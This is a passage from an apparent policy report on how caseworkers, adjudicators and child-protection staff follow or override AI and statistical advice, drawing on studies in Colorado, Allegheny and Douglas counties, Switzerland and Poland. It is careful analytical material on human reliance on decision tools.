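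Users had mixed opinions of the chatbot. Its Net Promoter Score, the percentage of users who would actively recommend a product minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic about it, was 11. Since 40% would actively recommend the chatbot, about 29% must have been unenthusiastic. Too few people answered the pilot's final survey to tell whether the chatbot made the work less of a strain.

The report's headline finding is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 49% to about 69%, a gain of 20 percentage points, would count as 40%. In the experiment, caseworkers averaged 70.4% across all the simulated chatbots, a relative gain of 44%. On the straight line fitted to the results, caseworkers would score about 70% with a chatbot that is 85% accurate, like Nava's on the multiple-choice questions. The 40% estimate is therefore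 reasonable for a tool of that quality under the experiment's favourable conditions.

It is not a measurement of the chatbot in use. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the full report, presents the 40% as a result of the experiment and the pilot together, and also states that the tool reduced the effort of learning the rules. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on that effort as promising but inconclusive. The accuracy figure relies on simulated suggestions, most of which went to caseworkers with a more accurate chatbot than Nava's. (Nava staff helped to write both the report and the research paper, so neither is an independent evaluation.)

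The reasons caseworkers gave for not using the chatbot may matter more than the average number of prompts. In Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), written during the pilot, some caseworkers said they checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool was there. Others preferred official websites, or worried that the rules in its answers were out of date and wanted to see when they were last updated. Some felt they already knew the answer, and the chatbot also had no information about local shelters and hotlines.

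These people never asked for advice, so they had none to override. A log of responses to advice would miss them, although the client loses just as much as when a caseworker reads a correct answer and rejects it. Penda's clinicians in Nairobi also often went without advice when they had to click a button to get it.

Letting caseworkers choose when to consult the chatbot has one advantage over the experiment, which put a suggestion beside every question. If caseworkers ask mainly when they are unsure, they will use the chatbot mostly on hard questions, where it helps, and seldom on easy ones, where its wrong answers do the most damage. This works only if they know when they need help. A caseworker who is confident but mistaken about a rule will not open the chatbot and will give the client wrong advice. An eligible client who is told there is no point in applying may never apply to the agency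 that decides the case.

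## AI drafting help for unemployment adjudicators in Colorado

In Colorado, government staff who decide unemployment claims used the AI tool, which gave its advice as a draft for them to edit. Someone who quits a job can still qualify for benefits if the reason was good enough, so the adjudicator has to find out why the person left.

Workers and their former employers often give incomplete or contradictory accounts. For instance, a worker might mention in passing that the workplace was short-staffed and unsafe. The adjudicator then sends written questions to establish whether those problems meet the legal test, and may have to send more if the first set misses something. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, who described the project for the US Department of Labor, write that this back-and-forth can leave people waiting for weeks or months.

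Writing good questions takes practice. Magesh and colleagues watched adjudicators at work and found that many had built their own spreadsheets of questions, which they searched, copied from and adapted to each claim. An AI tool that helps write questions also leaves the decision to a person, which matters legally because federal rules reserve eligibility decisions for "merit staff", meaning civil servants. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, find it unclear how much of the analysis a state may hand to an AI tool.

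### How the tool worked

One language model suggested topics, such as "employer's response to COVID-19 concerns", and a second drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator picked. Before the drafting, adjudicators could type extra instructions, such as to add a topic or keep the list short. They could skip the whole process if they thought the claim needed no follow-up.

Both models were small versions of Meta's Llama 3 that could run inside the agency's secure system. The researchers trained the question-writing model on 46,000 examples from the adjudicators whom managers considered most experienced, after a larger model had tidied the wording. The model therefore learned to imitate those adjudicators' questions, which is not quite the same as learning which questions lead to correct decisions.

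### A trial on 200 old claims

The agency recruited eight adjudicators, who alternated between a week with the tool and a week without it. The researchers drew 200 past claims in which the worker had quit, leaving out any that one of the eight had handled. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

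Six reviewers from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send. They made 1,598 comparisons, some involving unedited model drafts or the questions the agency had originally sent. Since the claims were old, nobody answered the new questions. The trial measured how good the questions looked to experts, not whether they led to faster or more accurate decisions.

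Adjudicators finished their drafts an average of 4 seconds sooner with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.8, the tool is unlikely to save more than about a minute per claim on average. Adjudicators got through some of the simplest claims faster, but on complex ones, editing cancelled out the time they saved on writing.

Adjudicators sent follow-up questions in 87% of claims whether or not they had the tool. With the tool, the average number of questions per follow-up rose from 3.8 to 4.3. The extra questions are a small burden on the people who answer them, and could be worthwhile if they prevent a second round. Reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with the tool and without it.

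### Better than the old questions, but so were unaided drafts

| Drafts compared | Pairs | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool or without it | 750 | No clear preference |
| Unedited model draft or original questions | 90 | 54% model, 31% original |
| Written without the tool or original questions | 105 | 56% new, 26% original |
| With the tool or unedited model draft | 202 | Clearly the edited draft |

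A small model, with no human editing, wrote questions that experts tended to prefer to those the agency had sent, though with only 90 pairs the difference could be due to chance. Adjudicators working without the tool also wrote questions that beat the originals, by at least as much. An agency that tested the tool only against its past work would have credited the AI with an improvement that its staff could make on their own.

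Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations of why the unaided drafts were so good. The eight adjudicators may have been better than average, since managers helped select them. They also worked without a backlog and saw all the relevant information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). The trial cannot separate these explanations because the people, the working conditions and the observation all differed from normal at once.

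Each explanation leads to a different forecast. If the eight were unusually skilled, a tool that didn't help them might still help their less skilled colleagues. If the difference came from having time and a tidy screen, the agency could get much of the improvement without AI. If it came from being in a study, the tool might help more in ordinary work, as long as adjudicators still edited the drafts carefully when they weren't being observed.

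The researchers conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and would probably improve quality in practice, especially during a backlog. The comparison seems too generous, because reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's unedited ones. Adjudicators apparently edited the model's somewhat weaker drafts up to the standard they already reached without it, which would explain why the tool improved neither speed nor quality. The prediction about backlogs is plausible, since rushed staff probably write worse questions, but they would probably also edit the model's drafts less.

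### Two adjudicators who improved

Two of the eight said the tool often suggested topics they might otherwise have missed. These two asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred those drafts to the ones they wrote alone. Their unaided drafts had been clearly weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool.

This is the most encouraging result of the trial, because whether someone gets benefits should not depend on which adjudicator opens the file. But it comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by their answer to a survey question after they had used the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may especially help less experienced staff. These two did weaker work unaided, but the paper does not show that they had less experience. A trial with newly hired adjudicators, which the researchers propose,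 would be a much better test.

### What counts as overriding a draft

Adjudicators used 22% of the model's drafts unchanged and replaced about 1% entirely. The override rate is therefore 78% if any edit counts as an override, but only about 1% if the adjudicator must replace the whole draft. Neither rate is very informative about the roughly 77% of drafts that adjudicators partly kept.

The researchers measured editing by comparing three-word sequences in the draft and the final version. This method measures changes in wording better than changes in substance. Suppose a draft contains five questions, one of them irrelevant, and fails to ask whether the worker had reported a safety problem. Adjudicator A deletes the irrelevant question and adds the missing one, while Adjudicator B rewrites all five in a friendlier tone. B changes far more words than A but still follows the draft's bad advice,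 which A corrected.

Adjudicators probably discarded so few drafts partly because the drafts followed topics they had already chosen. The model's list of topics was also a form of advice, and over-reliance on that list might do the most harm. If the model leaves out an important topic and the adjudicator doesn't think of it either, a record of the edits will not show the omission.

Magesh and colleagues found little evidence that adjudicators relied too much or too little on the model. Adjudicators' edits improved the drafts on average, so they weren't just approving whatever the model wrote. But nobody labelled the questions as good or bad, so the trial cannot show how often adjudicators kept a bad question or deleted a good one. The drafts they left unchanged may have been the best ones or the ones they read least carefully.

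Hospitals have the same difficulty with software that drafts replies to patients' messages. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of its wording. The acceptance rate is therefore 58% by one definition and 25% by the other. (The researchers suspect that some clinicians opened the draft by accident.)

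Other hospitals report even less use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several live tests in which clinicians used between 12% and 20% of drafts, and one in which they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. The contrast with Colorado is probably due in large part to the hospital software writing a reply whether or not the clinician wanted one, whereas the adjudicators had asked for each draft and told the model what to cover.

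An override is easier to define when the AI drafts the decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. The case's referee must approve each ruling, and a referee who reverses the outcome has plainly overridden the advice. The contract requires the tool to be 90% accurate, as judged by state workers, so referees may have to catch as many as one wrong ruling in ten.

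Checking the rulings could also use up much of the time saved. Officials say the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review can add another 10 to 30. Without AI, the simplest appeals take about 10 minutes, so those could take longer with the tool.

### A popular tool that saved no time

All eight Colorado adjudicators rated the tool as useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two said sometimes. Five considered the draft questions very good or excellent, and all eight said it was important to edit them. Only half thought the tool saved time, so their answers to that question were a better guide to the measured result than their general enthusiasm.

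People can have good reasons to like a tool that doesn't save time. Copying questions out of a spreadsheet is tedious, and editing a draft may take less effort than writing one from scratch. Hu and colleagues describe a hospital pilot in which AI drafts left reply times unchanged, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. A similar effect would help an office that struggles to keep its staff, though the Colorado trial did not measure effort.

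In the Dutch hospital's records, clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft typically spent 14 seconds less on writing than those who started with a blank reply, but 19 seconds more on reading before they began. Total time was about the same (a median of 153 seconds against 157), which suggests that the extra reading offset the time saved on writing. Checking also takes time in benefits offices, so a draft saves time there only if checking and correcting it is quicker than writing from scratch.

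People's predictions about how they will use a tool are also weak evidence of how they will actually use it, as the decline in chatbot use in Los Angeles showed. The Colorado adjudicators gave their opinions after a trial in which the researchers assigned them to use the tool every other week.

The tool's reputation now goes beyond the evidence. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* reports that it won a national award, largely because the team had tested it rigorously and published the results. That praise is deserved. But Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the project, calls it "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions" in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*. The trial found no significant saving in drafting time and did not measure how long decisions took.

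### Finding the missing facts

A larger model might well write better questions than the small one in the trial. But the task depends on recognising when a claim lacks a fact needed to decide it, and larger models have had trouble with this. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this skill with 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law, deliberately leaving essential facts out of 56% of them. Four AI systems, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had access to the official guidance, but they correctly withheld a decision in an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 68% of them.

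Detailed instructions to withhold a decision when facts were missing raised GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%. But they lowered its score on complete cases from 85% to 68%, because the model then withheld decisions too often.

A more structured method avoided most of this trade-off. The software listed every legal requirement, checked each one against the facts, then reviewed its own findings before it could decide. It scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. The incomplete cases were made by removing facts from complete stories, whereas real claims often contain vague or disputed accounts. No adjudicators used the system, so nobody knows whether they would follow its advice.

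A checklist of missing facts would be easier to evaluate than a finished draft. The adjudicator could accept or reject each item separately, and the agency could later check which rejected items mattered.

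## Risk scores in child-protection screening

When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, child-protection staff must decide whether to investigate the family. In some places they see a risk score from a statistical model. According to StateScoop, only a handful of US agencies use such scores, but researchers have studied how staff there respond to them in real cases.

A benefits agency can learn only so much from these scores, because a score is a prediction, whereas an eligibility decision applies rules to facts. The SNAP rules establish whether a client can deduct the cost of a medical trip, but nothing establishes whether a score of 15 was right, because a child at low risk can still come to harm. The score is also only one part of the decision. The human-services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses such a score, describes it as part of a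 "holistic consideration of risk" (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). A worker can therefore have good reason not to investigate a family even when its score is high and accurate. Studies of these scores can show how much they change decisions, but not how often staff followed right and wrong advice.

The type of task may also affect how people respond to advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that most studies of over-reliance involve tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosis, while most studies of people rejecting good advice involve forecasts. Eligibility decisions are closer to diagnosis, so benefits caseworkers may follow wrong advice more readily than child-protection staff do.

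### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, launched its screening tool in August 2016. The tool uses county records on the people named in a report, such as earlier reports and criminal history. It predicts whether the county will remove each child from home and whether someone will report the child again. Staff see one number from 1 to 20, the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor can approve a decision not to investigate.

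Between the launch and December 2017, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could treat a family with a long child-welfare history as having none. De-Arteaga and her co-authors compared the scores that staff had seen with recalculated ones. The error let them study how staff respond to wrong scores, which it would have been unethical to test by deliberately showing staff wrong scores.

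Most errors were small, but errors were very common. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later reanalysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova with the same main title, tabulates 10,946 reports from this period. The displayed score matched the recalculated one in only 22% of them, and was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. The "mandatory" label was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had it.

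After the launch, staff decisions matched the scores more closely. Staff still investigated about 45% of reports, probably because the county couldn't handle more, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the reports that should have had the label, up from 58%. In the reanalysis, which covers about twice as many reports, that share rose from 65% to 77%, while the share for all other reports fell from 61% to 49%.

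Staff investigated only 66% of the reports that displayed the "mandatory" label. In the reanalysis, some reports that should have displayed the label did not, and staff investigated them about as often as those that did, so the label may not explain the shift. Most of the reports missing the label still displayed fairly high scores. The researchers suggest that the tool may also have led staff to pay more attention to family histories.

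### Whether staff caught the errors

When the label appeared by mistake, staff investigated 57% of the reports, compared with 66% of all labelled reports. This suggests that they followed wrong labels a little less often, but the evidence is weak because the reanalysis found only 41 wrongly labelled reports. In a group that small, a difference of nine percentage points is about four reports.

The same 41 reports also show possible signs of over-reliance. Staff seemed to investigate them more often than similar reports without a label, and those investigations led to services for the family less often. Staff may have resisted wrong labels more than right ones but still deferred to them too much.

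The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who do not see the score, then accepted more than half of the families whose scores were too low for services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were evidently finding many of the riskier families despite the misleading scores.

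They may not have noticed the errors. A screener who never looked at the score could have produced the same pattern by listening to the caller and reading the family's records, which still showed the correct history. Even before the tool launched, staff were more likely to investigate families that the model would have given high scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have found the fault if the tool had shown the data behind each score, but that they might also have stopped checking the original records. People who work from original records can reach a sound decision without realising that the advice is wrong.

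Many of these staff had also learned the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. If that experience helped staff withstand the fault, the protection will weaken as senior workers leave.

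### What Allegheny staff knew and what managers expected

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed 13 of the county's screeners and supervisors and watched most of them at work. Staff often knew things that were missing from the model's data. One family's score seemed high because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In other cases, parents in a dispute had pushed up the score by repeatedly reporting each other. Another score was low because the data didn't include a visiting relative who might endanger the child.

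Staff knew much less about the tool itself. Its designers had kept the details from them, fearing that staff would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Staff made up for this by guessing scores before they appeared and comparing notes. Their guesses were often accurate, but they held some false beliefs about the tool. For example, they thought that adding people to a report raised the score, when in fact a larger number of children lowered it.

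Staff sometimes agreed with the scores because of pressure. Overriding a "mandatory" label required a written explanation, and staff had heard that an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Some said they occasionally went along with a score against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less than before, partly because they had given up on getting it improved. Anyone looking only at the county's records could mistake that decline in disagreement for growing trust.

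### Racial disparities

Overrides can widen or narrow the differences between groups. In the reanalysis, staff investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports before the launch. Afterwards the figures were 62% and 53%, so the gap remained nine percentage points. If the county had investigated only the families with the highest scores, the gap would have been 15 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites another Allegheny study, which similarly concluded that workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding it.

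Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that a comparison with the tool acting alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use it that way. They compared actual decisions before and after the launch, using data up to 2020. They found that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and White children in investigations, originally 11 percentage points, by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or about half. (Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool.)

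The software fault may explain why the earlier analysis found no change. Rittenhouse's team found the effect mainly among the highest-risk reports, where the tool makes an investigation the default. The earlier data end in December 2017, and most of the labels that should have triggered the default were missing in that period. If so, staff narrowed the gap partly by following the default, although their overrides also kept it smaller than it would have been under the tool alone.

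### Douglas County: the score comes last

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 reports. A team looked up the family's history, read the new report and agreed on a provisional decision. It then opened the score if the county's randomised trial had given it access. The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. Staff were told in training that the score did not take the current report into account and did not dictate the decision.

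Teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgment. One worker said a low score after a decision not to investigate "makes sense", and the researchers found no case in which staff questioned a score that supported their view. Staff had little use for mid-range scores, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted rate of removal for each score, which could have made mid-range scores easier to interpret, but nobody discussed those percentages.

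When a score contradicted the team's judgment, staff usually explained it away. Some of their reasons were sound. The model had no information about an injury described in the current report, or about a recent divorce that might have set off a parent's drinking. Others were guesses. Several workers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but this model did not use criminal records.

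Clinicians who had already given an answer often switched when advice contradicted it, but these teams had just reached agreement and knew details that the model lacked. They were also unlikely to learn from a mistake, because a team that dismissed a high score would usually see nothing to suggest it had been wrong. Even at a score of 20, the model predicted that only 35% of children would be taken from home within two years.

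Only two decisions changed because of a score, both in favour of further action. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, although it was unsure what had caused the child's injuries. It reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, it alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. The share of contradictory scores that changed a decision was higher than two in 207, because only some of the 207 reports came with a score and many scores were consistent with the team's decision.

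Scores and decisions were not significantly associated. Eiermann and colleagues take this as confirmation that scores rarely changed anyone's mind, but that alone would not explain it. If decisions and scores both reflected risk, they should have matched to some extent even if nobody looked at the scores, as they did in Allegheny before the launch. Staff wanted to know whether the allegation needed a response now, while the model predicted removal over two years, which may explain the lack of association. Allegheny staff also complained about this mismatch.

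The sample may also have been too small to show an association. Given the reported margin of error, the odds of an investigation could still have been about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, and staff knew researchers would study them.

### What the trials found

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results of the Douglas County trial in 2025. According to a summary by Eiermann's team, staff who could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, with no matching change for low-risk ones. The researchers suspect that staff worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. The two changed decisions in the transcripts fit this explanation.

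Two other trials found larger benefits. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors received a score along with the usual case records, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, while decisions about lower-risk children barely changed. The score also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

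In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised access to a risk score in another child-protection agency. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary of the trial, access reduced the number of children admitted to hospital with injuries, possibly because the score let staff concentrate on other important details of the allegations. If so, a score can improve decisions without staff simply following it, and an acceptance rate would not measure all of its value.

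### Why the two counties differ

Staff in both Allegheny and Douglas had information that their county's model lacked, so this information cannot explain much of the difference between the two counties. Staff knew the details of the allegation, whereas the Douglas model used nothing from the current report and the Allegheny model used only broad categories, which the county added in 2018.

The timing of the score is a more likely explanation. An Allegheny screener runs the tool before making a recommendation, and the supervisor has the score when making the final decision. In Douglas, the score appeared after the team had decided, so it could affect the decision only if someone was willing to reopen the discussion. Northampton supervisors also received the score with the case records, and it changed their decisions about high-risk children.

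The counties also expected different things of their staff. In Allegheny, a high score made an investigation the default, and rejecting it meant extra work and possible attention from managers. Douglas County told staff to consider the score in their final decision, but no score required a particular action. Even so, one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score".

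The counties differed in several ways at once, so these comparisons cannot show which difference mattered most. The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. The Allegheny researchers had more than 20,000 decisions with which to detect a shift of 12 percentage points among the highest-risk reports. In Douglas, a shift of that size would have affected very few of the decisions in the transcripts.

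### Following advice that fits one's beliefs

The behaviour in Douglas County resembles selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for it in experiments where participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second experiment, however, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

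The same researchers did not find this pattern in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to bias. The Allegheny data also show no sign that staff followed the scores differently for Black children than for other children. The evidence that officials follow advice selectively because of ethnic stereotypes is therefore weak.

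In Douglas County, staff protected their own reading of the case. That reading came from evidence about the family, so protecting it is more defensible than protecting a stereotype, but it still makes advice less useful. A score can correct a decision only when it differs from the staff's judgment, and staff explained those scores away. An acceptance rate would hide this problem because it would count every score a team welcomed as accepted advice, even though none of those scores changed a decision.

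## Statistical advice in Swiss and Polish job centres

Allegheny County made an investigation the default for high scores, while Douglas County let its teams disregard the score. The contrast is sharper between job centres in Switzerland and Poland. Swiss caseworkers could ignore computed advice without doing anything, and the advice had no detectable effect on their choices. Polish caseworkers had to justify any departure from the computer's advice, and they almost never departed from it. The simplest explanation is that both groups did whatever took the least effort.

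### The Swiss experiment

Swiss caseworkers decide whether to send an unemployed client to a programme and which one to use, such as a language course or a subsidised job. Earlier research had suggested that their choices of programme were no better than random. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a trial of software meant to help them choose.

The software drew on the records of 460,442 people who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. For each current client, it predicted how many months of stable employment the client would have in the next year after starting each type of programme, or after waiting. (A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months.) The predictions for one client looked like this:

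| Option | Predicted months in stable work |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer training | 6.1 |
| Further training in the client's occupation | 5.7 |
| Language training | 4.1 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job-search and personality courses | 2.7 |

Caseworkers saw the predictions on a website that marked the best options in green and the worst in red. If the data could not clearly separate the top options, all of them were green. In this example, waiting and computer training both counted as best. Caseworkers had a one-hour introduction to the website and were completely free to use it or not.

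The trial ran from May or June to December 2005 in 21 employment offices. The researchers randomly assigned 146 caseworkers to have access to the predictions and 137 to work without them. They had already excluded caseworkers who refused to take part, so the most hostile were probably not in the trial. The software also made hidden predictions for the comparison group's clients, so the researchers could measure how often choices matched the advice by coincidence, as in the Spanish study of an AI diagnostic assistant.

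| Measure of agreement | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker chose the top option within 90 days | 12% | 12% |
| Caseworker chose any of the best options within 90 days | 29% | 29% |
| Client went to a programme, and one of the first three was the top option | 27% | 26% |

An agency without a comparison group might have reported that caseworkers followed 29% of the advice, when all of that agreement was apparently coincidence. (These figures leave out Geneva, where caseworkers hardly ever opened the predictions and the offices were testing another tool at the same time.)

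Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37% of the clients in the group with access, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. The most active caseworker opened them for 83% of clients. Use declined slowly during the trial.

Looking at the predictions might still have changed some choices. Caseworkers picked which clients to look up, and more often picked people who had been unemployed repeatedly, so comparing those clients with the rest would be misleading. Behncke and colleagues used the random assignment instead. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

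effect of viewing = (agreement with access − agreement without access) ÷ share of clients looked up

The formula assumes that a prediction nobody opened had no effect. Since the two groups agreed with the advice equally often, the estimated effect of viewing it was about zero. A difference of one percentage point between the groups would have meant an estimated effect of nearly three points, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

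### Why the advice changed nothing

Behncke and colleagues rule out that caseworkers were already making the recommended choices, because their actual choices were very different. They suggest that caseworkers either trusted their own experience more or did not want to cooperate with a tool that might later limit their freedom. The second motive is plausible, since a similar system in Canada never reached job centres, partly because staff saw it as a threat to their jobs. But the researchers inferred both motives from caseworkers' behaviour and have no direct evidence of either.

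The advice would also have been hard to follow in full. Waiting was the top option for only about 13% of clients in the group with access, but caseworkers did not send about two thirds of that group to any programme. Some of these people presumably found work first. Even so, an office that always followed the top recommendation would have needed programme places for more than twice as many people, and the predictions did not account for waiting lists or cost.

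Caseworkers may also have wanted something different for their clients. In a survey of Swiss caseworkers, about 40% said their main goal for low-skilled clients was a better personal situation, 35% said lasting work and 25% said a quick return to work. A caseworker who sends a client on a course to rebuild confidence has little use for a prediction of months in employment. Teams in Douglas County had a similar problem with their risk score.

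The Swiss trial could not show whether the advice would have helped people find work, because caseworkers did not act on it. Their behaviour looks like under-reliance, but it may have been a reasonable response to mediocre predictions. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers a bonus for following the advice during a pilot, which would make it possible to test the advice.

### The Polish profiles

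In May 2014, Poland's labour ministry introduced a questionnaire that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The software took eight answers, such as age and education, from the person's registration. The caseworker entered the rest during an interview, choosing from fixed options. Each answer scored between zero and eight points, and a formula used the scores to assign the person a profile.

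The profile determined what help the person could get. People in profile I, whom the formula rated the most employable, got help finding vacancies and only a few other services. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile III could get very little. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

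Officially, the software only gave advice. The caseworker could confirm the profile or choose another, but had to justify only a change. HIIG also says the rules made a profile difficult to change.

Polish caseworkers changed the profile in less than 1% of cases, according to official data that Tarkowski cites in *Poland*, part of a survey of automated decision-making. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the rate below 4%. The two figures are compatible, though they may cover different periods or offices. Either rate would be very low for advice with such large consequences.

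Caseworkers did not necessarily agree with the other 96% or more. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. Some staff treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to suit the client.

The adjustments did not always show up as overrides, because caseworkers sometimes changed the answers they entered instead. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 options, and more than one was often defensible. If a caseworker chose a different option to get the profile they wanted and then confirmed that profile, they would be recorded as having accepted the advice. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened, so the official override rate is a minimum estimate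 of how often staff departed from the formula.

The error rate is just as uncertain, because a "wrong" profile is hard to define. The law required help that suited the person's needs, but the ministry originally tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, without testing whether the profiles reflected those needs. A caseworker who saw that a client needed training therefore had no way to show that profile III was a miscalculation.

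Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that the scheme shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. Clients could do little about a wrong profile themselves, so caseworkers' ability to change it was an important safeguard, though staff rarely used it openly.

The scheme ended because of a legal challenge. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, published a critical report based on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It called for a right of appeal and campaigned against the scheme. In 2016 Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the profiling rules in the constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, which ruled unanimously against them in 2018. The court's objection was procedural, because parliament had left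 a ministerial regulation to specify which personal data the scheme used instead of doing so in a statute. The ruling did not depend on how rarely caseworkers changed a profile. The government abandoned profiling in 2019.

### How much effort explains

| | To follow the advice | To go against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Switzerland** | Log in, read the predictions and arrange the recommended option | Do nothing |
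| **Poland** | Confirm the profile | Choose another profile and justify it |

Swiss caseworkers ignored the advice and Polish caseworkers accepted it, as we would expect if caseworkers take the easiest path. This would also explain why some Polish caseworkers changed an answer in the questionnaire, which let them get a different profile without giving a justification. Hospital doctors behave similarly, dismissing most drug alerts when one click is enough but complying far more often when they have to call the pharmacy to override one.

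But some of the Swiss results are hard to explain by effort alone. Once a caseworker had decided to send a client on a course and had looked at the predictions, switching to the recommended course should have taken little extra work. Yet among clients who went to a programme, access to the predictions barely changed how often they went to the recommended one (27% against 26%), and the estimated effect of viewing the predictions was also close to zero. Only Zürich showed a possible effect (34% against 27%), which could be due to chance. The comparison is also not fully random, because the advice may have affected who went to a programme. Most Swiss caseworkers seem to have preferred their own choice even when following the advice was fairly easy.

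Allegheny County is another difficulty, because staff there overrode about a third of "mandatory" labels even though they had to justify it in writing. Apart from what staff knew about the allegation, one difference is that following the label meant somebody had to investigate the family, whereas confirming a Polish profile created no work. The relevant measure is probably how much more effort overriding takes than following, rather than the effort of overriding by itself.

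### Other explanations

Heavy caseloads could have contributed in both countries. The median Swiss caseworker dealt with 163 clients during the trial, and Polish job centres had long complained of having too many clients. A rushed caseworker is less likely to open an optional website and more likely to confirm whatever is on the screen, so a heavy caseload would make caseworkers more inclined to choose whichever option takes less effort. The Swiss researchers did not report whether busier caseworkers looked up fewer predictions.

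Better training might have persuaded more Swiss caseworkers to open the predictions, since an hour is little time to learn what a statistical forecast can and cannot show. It is less clear that it would have changed their choices after they saw the predictions. The caseworkers who looked up most of their clients had plenty of practice with the website, but viewing the advice had no measurable effect on choices overall.

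Distrust is a good explanation for the Swiss results but a poor one for the Polish results. Many Polish caseworkers had a low opinion of the tool and still confirmed its profiles. Distrust may lead people to reject advice mainly when rejecting it is easy. If so, a survey of staff attitudes would be a poor way to predict how often staff will override a tool.

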